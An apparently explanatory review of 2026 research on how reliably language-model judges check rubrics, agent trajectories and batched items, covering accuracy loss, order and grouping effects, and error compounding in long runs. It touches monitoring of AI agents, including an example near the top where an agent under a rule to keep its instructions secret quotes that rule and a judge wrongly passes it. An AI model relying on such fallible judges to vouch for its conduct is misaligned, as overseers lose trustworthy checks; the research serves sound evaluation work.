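Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 checks with human labels. Each check pairs one requirement with one finished piece of work. There are 1,615 checks on research reports, averaging about 7,100 tokens per report, and 843 on coding agents' trajectories, averaging about 49,400 tokens per trajectory.

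In one simplified example, an agent had instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused but quoted the rule as its reason. The judge had to check that the agent did not quote its instructions, but wrongly passed the agent because it had been right to refuse.

RuVerBench scores judges by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met requirements judged met + share of unmet requirements judged unmet)

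Peng and colleagues calculate balanced accuracy separately for four categories of requirement and average the results. A judge that passes everything scores 50% on this measure, and one that flips a coin scores 50% on average. Using balanced accuracy matters most for the coding checks, where passing everything would give an ordinary accuracy of 83%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged reports best, scoring 94.7, and GPT-5.4 judged coding trajectories best, scoring 89.4. The two groups of people who labelled the checks averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels. The best models therefore did about as well as people, even though the comparison favours people because their own verdicts went into the final labels. Weaker models fell behind mainly on the trajectories. Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, scored 89.8 on reports but 74.0 on coding.

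The leading judges mostly made different mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and found that two models' errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and the other two too permissive. The errors still weren't independent. If overlap means shared errors divided by all errors either model made, two unrelated judges that each got 8% of checks wrong would overlap by only about 4%.

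Cheaper judges may share more errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined the most confident mistakes of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text. On requirements with graded answers, three inexpensive language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

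Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped a little. In tests of six models by Peng and colleagues, three votes raised the coding score by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and more than five votes added little. If a judge is right with probability p each time, a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, so voting raises a 70% chance of being right to 78% but lowers a 30% chance to 22%. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding checks, and its score fell by 3.6 points with nine votes.

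### Several requirements per call

Peng and colleagues also had the six models check several requirements about the same piece of work in one call, on a fixed fifth of the benchmark. The table shows how many points balanced accuracy changed compared with checking one requirement per call.

| Model | Reports, 2 per call | Reports, 3 | Reports, 4 | Coding, 2 per call | Coding, 3 | Coding, 4 | Coding, 5 |
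|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −4.9 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 | −25.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −3.7 | −3.6 | −1.5 | −9.5 | +6.6 | −15.4 | −21.7 |

The sixth model, Qwen3.5-27B, gained 0.8 to 2.3 points on reports. All six models lost accuracy on coding with four or five requirements per call.

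These coding losses are very large. If each model scored about the same on this fifth of the benchmark as on the whole, its worst loss in the table would bring its balanced accuracy down to between about 45 and 55, which is about what it would get by flipping a coin or passing everything.

The size of the losses is less certain than their direction. Repeating the same single-requirement calls typically moved a model's coding score by about one point or less, so random variation between runs can't explain the losses. But only 145 of the 843 coding requirements were unmet, so the one-fifth subset that the researchers used probably had about 29. Changing about a dozen verdicts on those unmet requirements could cause a 20-point loss. The columns may also cover different trajectories, since only trajectories with at least five requirements can fill a five-requirement call. The 6.6-point gain for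 GPT-OSS-120B is probably noise of this kind.

Some of the loss may also come from unreadable verdicts, which Peng and colleagues replaced with random ones, pulling the score towards 50. Each verdict had to repeat the requirement's identifier, so models are less likely to have attached their verdicts to the wrong requirements, as they may have done in long lists of abstracts.

This test included none of the three leading judges. GPT-5.4 may well lose less accuracy than GLM-5.1, and the stronger models released since then may lose even less, but that needs measuring.

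### Shorter texts and smaller judges

Rao and Callison-Burch found little reason to check requirements separately on short texts. Three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, checked 1,021 texts such as exam answers, essays and chatbot replies, with about five requirements per text. On chemistry answers with about seven requirements each, judging all the requirements together rather than separately changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for two of the three judges.

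Separate calls multiplied the number of requests by 4.9 but the cost by only 1.2 to 1.8, partly because reasoning and explanations made up most of the cost either way. With a trajectory of 49,400 tokens, the repeated text would make up much more of the cost. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but usually only when it comes at the start of the prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch put the requirement before the text, so they paid full price for nearly all of the text in every call.

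Small models can judge less accurately when they check all requirements at once, even on ordinary answers to questions. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two small open models judge answers to medical and scientific questions, either one requirement at a time or all at once. Judging all at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. They measured accuracy as agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models, not with human judgments.

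The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, became more permissive when it judged all the requirements together. It recognised more of the met requirements but missed more of the unmet ones. In signal detection terms, it seems to have raised its threshold for reporting a fault. Its explanations also failed to support its verdicts more often. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

The smaller judge passed more requirements at every position in the list, but the increase was considerably larger at the beginning and middle than near the end. This is evidence against one possible cause of declining accuracy, the checker's own past output. A model has written few or no verdicts when it reaches the first requirements, so its earlier verdicts can't explain the large increase there.

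A judge that passes too many requirements is also less useful for comparing answers. Zhang and colleagues used the judges' scores to train other models, which requires different scores for better and worse answers. On science questions, when the smaller judge checked all requirements at once, the share of answer pairs it scored identically rose from 33% to 57% for one model in training and from 26% to 64% for another.

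### Judging every step of a trajectory

A judge can also check one trajectory step by step, so that each step is an item. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 trajectories of agents that used tools such as web search, with human labels for all 8,509 steps. Annotators marked each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and two annotators working independently agreed 89.1% of the time. Twenty models then labelled the same steps, each receiving a whole trajectory at once.

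The researchers measured step accuracy, the share of steps the judge labeled correctly, and first-error accuracy, the share of trajectories in which the judge identified the first incorrect step or correctly found none. In the longest quarter of trajectories, step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower, depending on the model, and first-error accuracy was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower.

First-error accuracy drops more partly because mistakes compound. To find a first error at step 12, a judge has to clear the eleven correct steps before it and then flag the twelfth. A judge that handles each step correctly 95% of the time, independently, would find a first error at step 12 54% of the time, compared with 81% for one at step 4.

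Compounding doesn't affect step accuracy in this way, but longer trajectories differ in other respects. Agents that fail often keep trying, so in three of the four sets of tasks the failed trajectories were longer on average. Failed trajectories also contained many more incorrect steps. In GAIA, a set of difficult research questions, 63% of steps in failed trajectories were incorrect, compared with 12% in successful ones. The judges whose errors Fan and colleagues examined in detail tended to label too many steps as correct. Such a judge would do worse on long trajectories even if length itself didn't affect its judgment.

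The labelling rules add to this problem. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as incorrect until the agent recovers. A judge that misses the original mistake may therefore misjudge those later steps too, and a long trajectory can have more of them. The results show that judges are less reliable on long trajectories, but not how much of the difference comes from length.

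Models usually scored higher when they reasoned at length before answering. The table shows average scores over the four sets of tasks for models with and without this reasoning mode.

| Model | Step accuracy without reasoning mode | Step accuracy with it | First-error accuracy without it | First-error accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3% | 81.6% | 55.0% | 65.8% |
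| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 75.9% | 56.8% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 72.8% | 55.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.0% | 68.5% | 43.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 63.2% | 40.7% | 46.0% |

Fan and colleagues told every model to analyse each step in writing before labelling it, so the comparison is between more reasoning and less. On the longest trajectories, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's accuracy fell a lot without its reasoning mode but stayed relatively stable with it. This result comes from only one model, and GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing from reasoning overall. The version of GPT-5.2 tuned for conversation did better than the reasoning version on both measures.

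### Looking for several faults at once

Human inspectors face a similar problem when an item can have several kinds of fault. Schlegel and Beneke (1986), in *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection*, showed twelve students computer displays of a cross made of the letter I on a background of scattered zeros. In half of the displays, the cross was off-centre, had one arm too long, or contained a T in place of an I. In some sets of 72 displays, the students knew which fault to look for, and in others any of the three could appear.

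| Condition | One kind of fault | Three kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Half a second per display | 88% correct | 83% correct |
| One second per display | 95% correct | 86% correct |
| Students set their own pace | 96% correct, 0.84 seconds | 92% correct, 1.36 seconds |

When the machine set the pace, looking for three kinds of fault lowered the students' accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. When they set their own pace, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but they took about 60% longer. With only six students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in accuracy. In earlier experiments by Geyer and colleagues with similar displays, people were consistently two seconds slower when they looked for three kinds of fault instead of one.

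*Task complexity in visual inspection* (1986) separated the effects of complexity on searching and deciding, the two stages of inspection in Drury's model. Its 66 participants, 18 professional inspectors and 48 students, looked for two, four or six kinds of fault. The number of kinds strongly affected searching, and whether they shared the same standard mainly affected deciding. The professionals did not perform significantly differently from the students.

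A rubric usually makes both stages harder, because each requirement calls for different evidence and has its own standard. But searching need not take much longer if one look can provide evidence for several requirements. The students took much less than three times as long to look for three faults as for one, presumably because each look at the cross gave them information about all three. Similarly, the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested on short texts wrote only about 2.5 to 3.2 times as much reasoning when a call contained about five requirements instead of one.

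A single read is much less likely to be enough for a long trajectory. The searches that show whether an agent looked up every supplier may be tens of thousands of tokens away from the edits that show whether it left the company's files unchanged. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is why batching hurts accuracy so much more on coding trajectories, where the evidence is spread over tool calls, edits, failures and repairs. In the batches of short items that Chen and colleagues tested, the evidence for each verdict was inside its own item. Reading a 49,400-token trajectory five separate times would cover about 247,000 tokens.

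If the judge does stop searching a trajectory early, the type of mistake it makes should depend on the requirement. It will tend to miss violations of a rule such as "never change the company's files". For a requirement such as "run the tests before finishing", it may miss the one place where the agent complied and wrongly report a violation.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. Trajectories differ from reports in more than length, and Peng and colleagues did not report how much reasoning the judges wrote per requirement. A better test would keep the requirements and the evidence the same and vary only how far apart the pieces of evidence are. If scattered searches are the cause, five requirements about the same few steps should lower accuracy much less than five about different parts of the trajectory.

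## Verdicts that depend on the other items in the batch

Batching can change many of a model's individual verdicts even when its average accuracy stays the same. A supplier whose record passes in one batch and fails in another has reason to complain, even if average accuracy is high.

### Separability

Xie and Alanwar describe an item's context in a batch by its position, its membership (which other items share the prompt) and the order of those other items. A checker is separable if changing these never changes its verdict on any item. A checker that sees one item per prompt is separable by construction.

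A model that writes a list of verdicts has no such guarantee, because it writes from left to right. If x stands for the texts of all k items and y₁ to yₖ for the verdicts, the probability of the whole list is

p(y₁, …, yₖ) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Each factor is conditioned on all the texts and any earlier verdicts, so another item can affect a verdict through its text or, if it was judged earlier, through its own verdict. A model could still learn to ignore both, so only an experiment can show how far a given model is from separable.

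### Regrouping the same items

Xie and Alanwar tested models on three tasks, with 2,000 items each. The models rated how harmful social-media comments were, graded students' short science answers against a reference answer, and guessed customers' star ratings from the text of their reviews. Each model judged every item alone and then three times in batches of 25, randomly grouped each time, writing one digit per item with no reasoning beforehand. The researchers converted the digits into yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether an answer was fully correct.

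One science question asked how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. The reference answer was that the optimum lies within the range, and a student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." The human grader marked this correct, and so did Qwen3-4B when it graded the answer alone. In three random batches, the model marked the same answer only partially correct twice and correct once. It gave its grade a probability of at least 85% every time. In the first batch, neither rewording the instructions nor renaming the labels that identify the answers changed the grade.

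Xie and Alanwar compared regrouping with trivial changes of this kind across all the items to see whether regrouping has a larger effect. The table also shows the change in AUROC, a measure of agreement with human labels. For the comments, AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

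| Measure | Five models, 4–9 billion parameters | Four models, 14–32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed by regrouping: harmful comments | 13.0–16.2% | 8.4–14.6% |
| Verdicts changed by regrouping: student answers | 10.7–21.7% | 5.9–10.6% |
| Verdicts changed by regrouping: star ratings | 2.9–3.9% | Not tested |
| Verdicts changed by the most disruptive trivial change (comments and answers) | 4.2–8.4% | 1.8–5.5% |
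| Change in AUROC from single items to batches (comments and answers) | −0.033 to +0.010 | −0.021 to +0.057 |

Regrouping the items changed more verdicts than trivial changes did for every model on both of the harder tasks. The difference was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points for the smaller models and 4.2 to 9.1 for the larger ones. Someone who looked only at AUROC would probably have approved batching for most of these models, and would have thought it improved the larger models' ratings of comments.

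The effect appears even in short batches. On the two harder tasks, 9% to 16% of verdicts differed from the single-item verdicts when a prompt held five items, and 12% to 23% differed when it held fifty. Most of the change comes from putting items in the same prompt at all, and making the batch ten times longer adds relatively little.

A model's confidence is also a poor guide to which verdicts are stable. Verdicts changed between groupings 14% to 38% of the time for items that a model had judged with low confidence when given them alone, but still changed 6% to 21% of the time for items it had judged with high confidence. Rechecking only the low-confidence items would therefore miss many of the unstable verdicts.

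None of these models is close to the strongest of late 2026, and models that reason about each item before judging it may be more stable. Too few models were tested to establish a trend with size, though the results for larger models are mildly encouraging. Within the Qwen3 family, batching changed 12.8% of the 8-billion-parameter model's verdicts on one set of comments and 17.0% of the 32-billion-parameter model's verdicts on a partly overlapping set.

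### Why accuracy hides the changes

The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict differs between two conditions, such as two groupings. For yes-or-no verdicts, an item flips exactly when one of its two verdicts is wrong and the other is right. If e_A and e_B are the shares of wrong verdicts in the two conditions, and e_AB is the share of items that are wrong in both, then

flip rate = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB

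Suppose a model checks the 200 supplier records in two different groupings and gets 40 wrong each time, for an accuracy of 80% in both. If 28 of the errors are on the same records, each run has 12 errors of its own, so 24 verdicts differ, a flip rate of 12%. The formula gives the same result: 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.12. At 80% accuracy, the flip rate can range from 0%, if the runs share all their errors, to 40%, if they share none.

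The formula also limits how unstable an accurate checker can be. A model that gets 1% of the records wrong in each grouping can change at most 2% of its verdicts. This helps explain the small effect on star ratings, where the models' AUROC was 0.96. Regrouping changed the number of stars a model wrote 16% to 21% of the time, but usually to a neighbouring rating on the same side of the line between three stars and four. Batching therefore disrupts verdicts most when the items are ambiguous.

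A summary score can mislead even when opposite changes don't fully cancel out. Hida and colleagues found that in one review, batching led Llama 3.3 70B to add 101 studies. The model's F2 score for that review, which gives extra weight to the hit rate, rose from 0.37 to 0.46, although 85 verdicts got worse and only 29 got better.

*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in models that score passages for a search engine, 20 to a prompt. Five trained models ranked passages almost equally well, scoring within 0.010 of one another on a standard measure. But when the researchers shuffled the passages and kept those that scored above a threshold, the sets kept from different orders overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the model (1 would mean identical sets).

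The other items in a batch can also change many verdicts even if they add little variance to the scores. Suppose, as in signal detection theory, that a model gives each item a hidden score and answers yes if the score is above a threshold. The other items push that score up or down a little. A push can flip the verdict only if the score is closer to the threshold than the size of the push, so the flip rate is roughly proportional to the typical push. The typical push is the square root of the variance of the pushes, so the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of that variance.

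Xie and Alanwar prove this for bell-shaped scores. If the threshold is at the median, so that half the items pass, and the context contributes a small share D of the total variance in scores, then

flip rate ≈ √(2D) / π

When context accounts for 1% of the variance in the hidden scores, about 4.5% of verdicts flip, and when it accounts for 10%, about 14% flip. Xie and Alanwar estimated this share of the variance, D, at 6% to 24% for the five smaller models on the comments and student answers. When D is small, a noticeable share of verdicts flips but AUROC hardly changes, because the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of D, while the loss of AUROC is proportional to D itself. The model of hidden scores is a simplification, but it predicted most patterns in the data to within about a percentage point.

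AUROC also does not reflect changes in the decision threshold, because it depends only on how a model ranks the items. Gemma-4, one of the smaller models, flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches. Three of the four larger models also flagged fewer comments in batches, by 9 to 17 percentage points. Models can shift in opposite directions on the same comments. In a separate sample of comments aimed at a racial group, Gemma-4's rate fell from 58% one at a time to 35% in batches, while GLM-4's rate rose from 49% to 55%.

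### Order, position and membership

Regrouping changes an item's position, its neighbours and the neighbours' order at once. To separate these factors, Xie and Alanwar also shuffled each batch without changing its members, gave items new neighbours while keeping their positions, and shuffled the neighbours around items that stayed in place. Comparing the results shows how much each factor contributes. For example, the main effect of membership is the difference in results between regrouping everything and shuffling the existing batch.

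In the five smaller models, the order of the neighbours accounted for 42% to 69% of the context's effect on the hidden scores, and the item's own position for 9% to 32%. Batch membership (which other items were present) accounted for 1% to 25%, with an average of 15%, and the rest came from position and membership acting together. A later experiment with more data put membership's share at 11% to 22%. Shuffling a batch changed 10% to 21% of verdicts, nearly as many as regrouping did. A company that always checks its supplier records in alphabetical order would get more consistent results, but the verdicts would still depend on that order.

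When Xie and Alanwar kept an item in place and shuffled its neighbours, its verdict changed 4% of the time in the first position and 10% to 12% of the time in the later positions they tested. This suggests that earlier verdicts affect later ones, since the first item has none before it.

In a more direct test, the researchers stopped each model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item. They replaced either the earlier verdicts or the texts of neighbouring items with those from another batch, left everything else unchanged, and recorded the new verdict.

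| Edit | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from another batch, texts unchanged | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts from another batch, earlier verdicts unchanged | 9–26% |
| Both from another batch | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Every earlier verdict lowered by one level where possible | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those the model gave the same items alone | 2–12% |

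The texts of other items and the earlier verdicts influence a model's verdict to a similar degree. Replacing both changed fewer verdicts than the two separate replacements did in total. One reason may be that an edited context contains verdicts that no longer match the texts, which tended to make the models less certain. The figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether a run of harsh verdicts makes the next one harsher or more lenient.

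The other texts in a batch can change a verdict even when there are no earlier verdicts to influence it. In an earlier study of content moderation in Chinese, Xie and Alanwar tested Jev, which writes no text. Putting 16 comments in a request instead of one changed 9.2% of verdicts on one test set and 10.7% on another. Running identical batches twice changed less than 2%.

### What voting leaves

Judging each batch several times in different orders and taking the majority verdict removes only some of the flips between two groupings. Xie and Alanwar tried this with the five smaller models on comments and student answers. After five orders, 60% to 69% of the flips remained. Nine orders left 52% to 60%, at nine times the cost.

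Voting across shuffled orders reduces flips slowly for two reasons. Shuffling a batch averages out the effects of order and position, but each item keeps the same neighbours, so the main effect of batch membership remains. A majority vote also discards how close each verdict was to the threshold. Even if membership had no effect, under the hidden-score model a vote across nine orders would leave 42% to 45% of the flips.

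Voting over different groupings also averages out the effect of which items share a batch, but it does not recover the verdicts a model gives to items checked alone. A verdict from one random batch differed from the single-item verdict for 10.9% to 19.8% of items, and the majority verdict over fifteen batches still differed for 8.4% to 17.8%. Batching therefore makes verdicts noisier and also shifts them systematically. A change in threshold explained about half of this disagreement for Gemma-4 and another model, Granite, on the comments. It explained less in the other cases, where most of the disagreement was specific to the item.

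Judging one item per prompt removes the dependence on other items, but it doesn't always give the better verdict. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict from fifteen batches matched the human label in more than half of the cases where it disagreed with the single-item verdict.

Training can reduce the dependence without repeated calls. Frohmann and colleagues had a model score the same passages in two different orders during training, and penalised it for differences between the two sets of scores. A single pass through the trained model selected passages more consistently than averaging the untrained model's results over ten orders. When another model answered questions using the top-scoring passages, reordering still changed 12.5% of its answers, compared with 14.9% to 16.4% for three other training methods that also took order into account.

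### Contrast and streaks in human judgement

People's judgements of an item also depend on the other items. In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people rate an item partly by where it falls in the range of items they have seen, and partly by its rank among them. An essay worth 60 marks out of 100 is 60% of the way up a set that runs from 0 to 100, but only 20% of the way up a set that runs from 50 to 100. A teacher who marks it among strong essays may therefore give it a lower grade.

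People's earlier decisions can also affect their later ones. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tended to avoid making the same decision twice in a row, regardless of the merits of the cases. The bias was slight, according to PBS's *How gambler's fallacy affects your decision making*. The proposed explanation is that people expect random sequences to alternate more often than such sequences do. A loan officer who has approved several applications in a row may feel that a rejection is due.

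The bias was stronger after longer streaks, among less experienced decision-makers, when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and when people had weaker incentives to be accurate. Quotas and a wish to treat all parties fairly explain the evidence less well. But Chen, Moskowitz and Shue could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look weak.

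Contrast and streak avoidance are hard to separate because a strong case usually also gets a favourable decision. Jones, Love and Maddox addressed this in experiments where people learned to sort items into categories. They made the categories probabilistic, so that any item could belong to any category. They could then hold either the previous item or its category constant and measure the effect of the other. The edits by Xie and Alanwar separate texts from verdicts in much the same way.

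The comparison with people has limits, because a person working through a pile can be influenced only by earlier items, whereas later items can also affect a model's early verdicts. Language models may also repeat verdicts where people would avoid doing so. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) put several mathematical solutions in one sequence and used a model's probabilities to judge where the first error in each one was. The combined score could become misleadingly high when every solution had the same label, wherever the errors were, and the researchers had to correct for this.

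### When comparison helps

Comparing an item with others in the batch can help when the standard is vague. The instruction "Rate how engaging this reply is from 1 to 5" doesn't define a 3, and seeing other replies helps the grader decide what a 3 means. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BatchEval*, had GPT-4 score texts ten at a time over five rounds, with new batches in each round, and averaged the scores. On a set of chatbot replies, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.752, compared with 0.700 for the best method that scored one text at a time.

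The correlation was 0.752 when each batch mixed good and bad texts, 0.731 when the batches were random, and 0.671 when each batch contained texts of similar quality. In batches of similar texts, the scores as a whole were also further from the texts' averages over all five rounds. This is roughly what Parducci's account would predict, since a batch of similar texts gives a misleading idea of the full range. Sorting items by quality before checking them creates such batches, so it is likely to make the scores worse.

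Averaging over changing batches also turns some of the instability into an advantage. Yuan and colleagues use a standard identity for squared errors:

error of the average score = average error of the single scores − variance of the single scores

Suppose people rate a text 4. If a model gives it 3 twice, the average is 3 and the squared error is 1. If the model gives it 3 and then 5, each score is just as far off, but the average is exactly right. When a model scores a text on its own several times, the scores tend to be alike, so averaging them removes little of the error. Scoring the text alongside different texts each time makes the scores vary more, and averaging then removes more of the error, as long as the single scores don't get much worse.

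Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, found this pattern when models judged how relevant passages were to a search. On legal searches, GPT-4o's ranking score after one round was 44.9% when it judged passages one at a time and 43.8% when it judged them in batches. Averaging fifteen rounds raised the score to 46.8% for passages judged one at a time and 51.3% for the best batched method.

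These gains depended on keeping the batches fairly small. With 30 passages per prompt, the three models that Korikov and colleagues tested could tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones about equally well throughout the batch. With 90, they lost most of this ability towards the end. The limit is probably higher for newer models, but this is one of the few experiments to show discrimination falling with an item's position in a batch.

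Gadetsky and colleagues used joint judgement only for training. They trained a model to find the errors that the original model considered most plausible when it saw several solutions together. The trained model then checked solutions one at a time. On olympiad problems, it scored 42.7, against 29.4 for the original model, on a measure that combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint judgement for the improvement, but the original model had no additional training, so training itself could account for some of it. If joint judgement does help, a model could learn from comparisons during training and still judge each item independently of the others.

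## A checker's own earlier errors in a long run

An agent that checks 200 supplier records can open them one at a time instead of receiving them all in one prompt. For each record, it looks the supplier up in the official register and writes a verdict. Everything it reads and writes usually stays in its context. If each record takes about 300 tokens, the context holds roughly 45,000 tokens by record 150. The instructions are then far back in the text, behind the results of 149 register searches and 149 of the agent's own verdicts, some of which may be wrong.

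Some models follow instructions less well as a session gets longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) told models never to use bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke the rule. More research has examined how a model's own past errors can make further errors more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

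### A running sum with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied every fact needed, so neither bad planning nor missing knowledge could explain a mistake. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early error didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

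The main test used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but measured accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed constant, it would have had to be below about 95.5% per turn, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect start.

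In the experiment that planted errors in the models' histories, large model size mostly removed the harm from length, at least over 100 turns, but not the harm from past errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history had no errors, but all three became less accurate as the share of errors in it rose. One possible reason is that models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Larger models are better at this kind of prediction, so their size gives them no obvious protection.

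Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that these models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The second is that their reasoning from earlier turns is removed from the context, so they may work on each turn more independently. The reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

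Simpler forms of reasoning helped less. Planted errors still lowered the accuracy of ordinary models that were prompted to write out their steps. Telling models to recheck their previous total at every turn helped the Gemma 3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

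Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one reply. GPT-5 could sum 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80% of the time, which would require about 99.99% accuracy per number if errors were independent. Claude Sonnet 4 could do the same with 432. Both are 2025 models, so the current limits are probably higher.

Self-conditioning may also affect agents on more realistic tasks, but the evidence is looser. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures and judged that some resembled self-conditioning: about 20% on GAIA's research questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks in a text-based simulator. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent might do that simply because it can't solve the problem, whatever its context contains. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) made a controlled comparison using conversations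 in which the model has to keep track of the time period under discussion. Models answered the last question less accurately when the context contained their own earlier answers than when it contained correct ones, and their accuracy fell quickly as the conversations grew longer.

### Which part of a long task fails

Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of their task separately. Over long runs, models stayed nearly perfect at looking up words and at adding pairs of numbers. Their accuracy slowly fell when they had to add each new number to a running total, and fell more when they also had to look the number up. The main difficulty was therefore keeping the running total correct. Comparing a supplier record with a register is closer to the lookup, where accuracy hardly fell.

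In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored several parts of a task within the same run. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 short records one after another. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy the record's code and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran the task 20 times and got similar results when repeating the experiment on a second machine.

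Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. The chance of a first duplicate error rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the next 200. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The rate of copying and adding errors was about 1.3 times as high in the second half, but the 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 2.3, so the rate may have fallen slightly or more than doubled.

The model did not get worse at spotting recent duplicates. When the original was 5 or 40 records back, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The extra errors in the second half came from missed duplicates with more distant originals and from false alarms. The model missed 28 of 160 duplicates whose originals were 150 or 300 records back, and it wrongly reported 39 of 3,740 new codes as duplicates, compared with 1 of 3,860 in the first half. This model raised more false alarms as the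 run went on, whereas people who monitor something for a long time usually flag less.

Self-conditioning probably doesn't fully explain these errors. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, duplicate errors still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, although eight errors are too few to be conclusive. The model may also confuse new codes with the growing number of old ones, an effect the experiment can't separate from that of length. An agent that searches for duplicate supplier records would have the same difficulty, but one that compares each record only with the register would not.

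The model's count was less reliable than its perfect score suggests. When Serval put irrelevant text before every record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, while its errors in copying and adding did not clearly change. In another test, Serval added 10 to one count in the model's own earlier output, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps every time.

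Larger models did much better at recognising duplicates. After step 173, Qwen3-32B's rate of first errors was about one twenty-eighth of the 8-billion-parameter model's. None of the models reasoned before answering, so Serval's results don't show whether reasoning would help here as it did with the running sum.

### "Cognitive fatigue"

Some researchers describe the decline in long outputs as tiredness. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, propose a fatigue index that a program can compute after every token:

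fatigue = 0.40 × loss of attention + 0.35 × abnormal entropy + 0.25 × drift

Each term ranges from 0 to 1. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one, and the first term rises as the model gives less attention to the original prompt. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the second term rises when entropy leaves a range the researchers consider healthy. Drift is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt.

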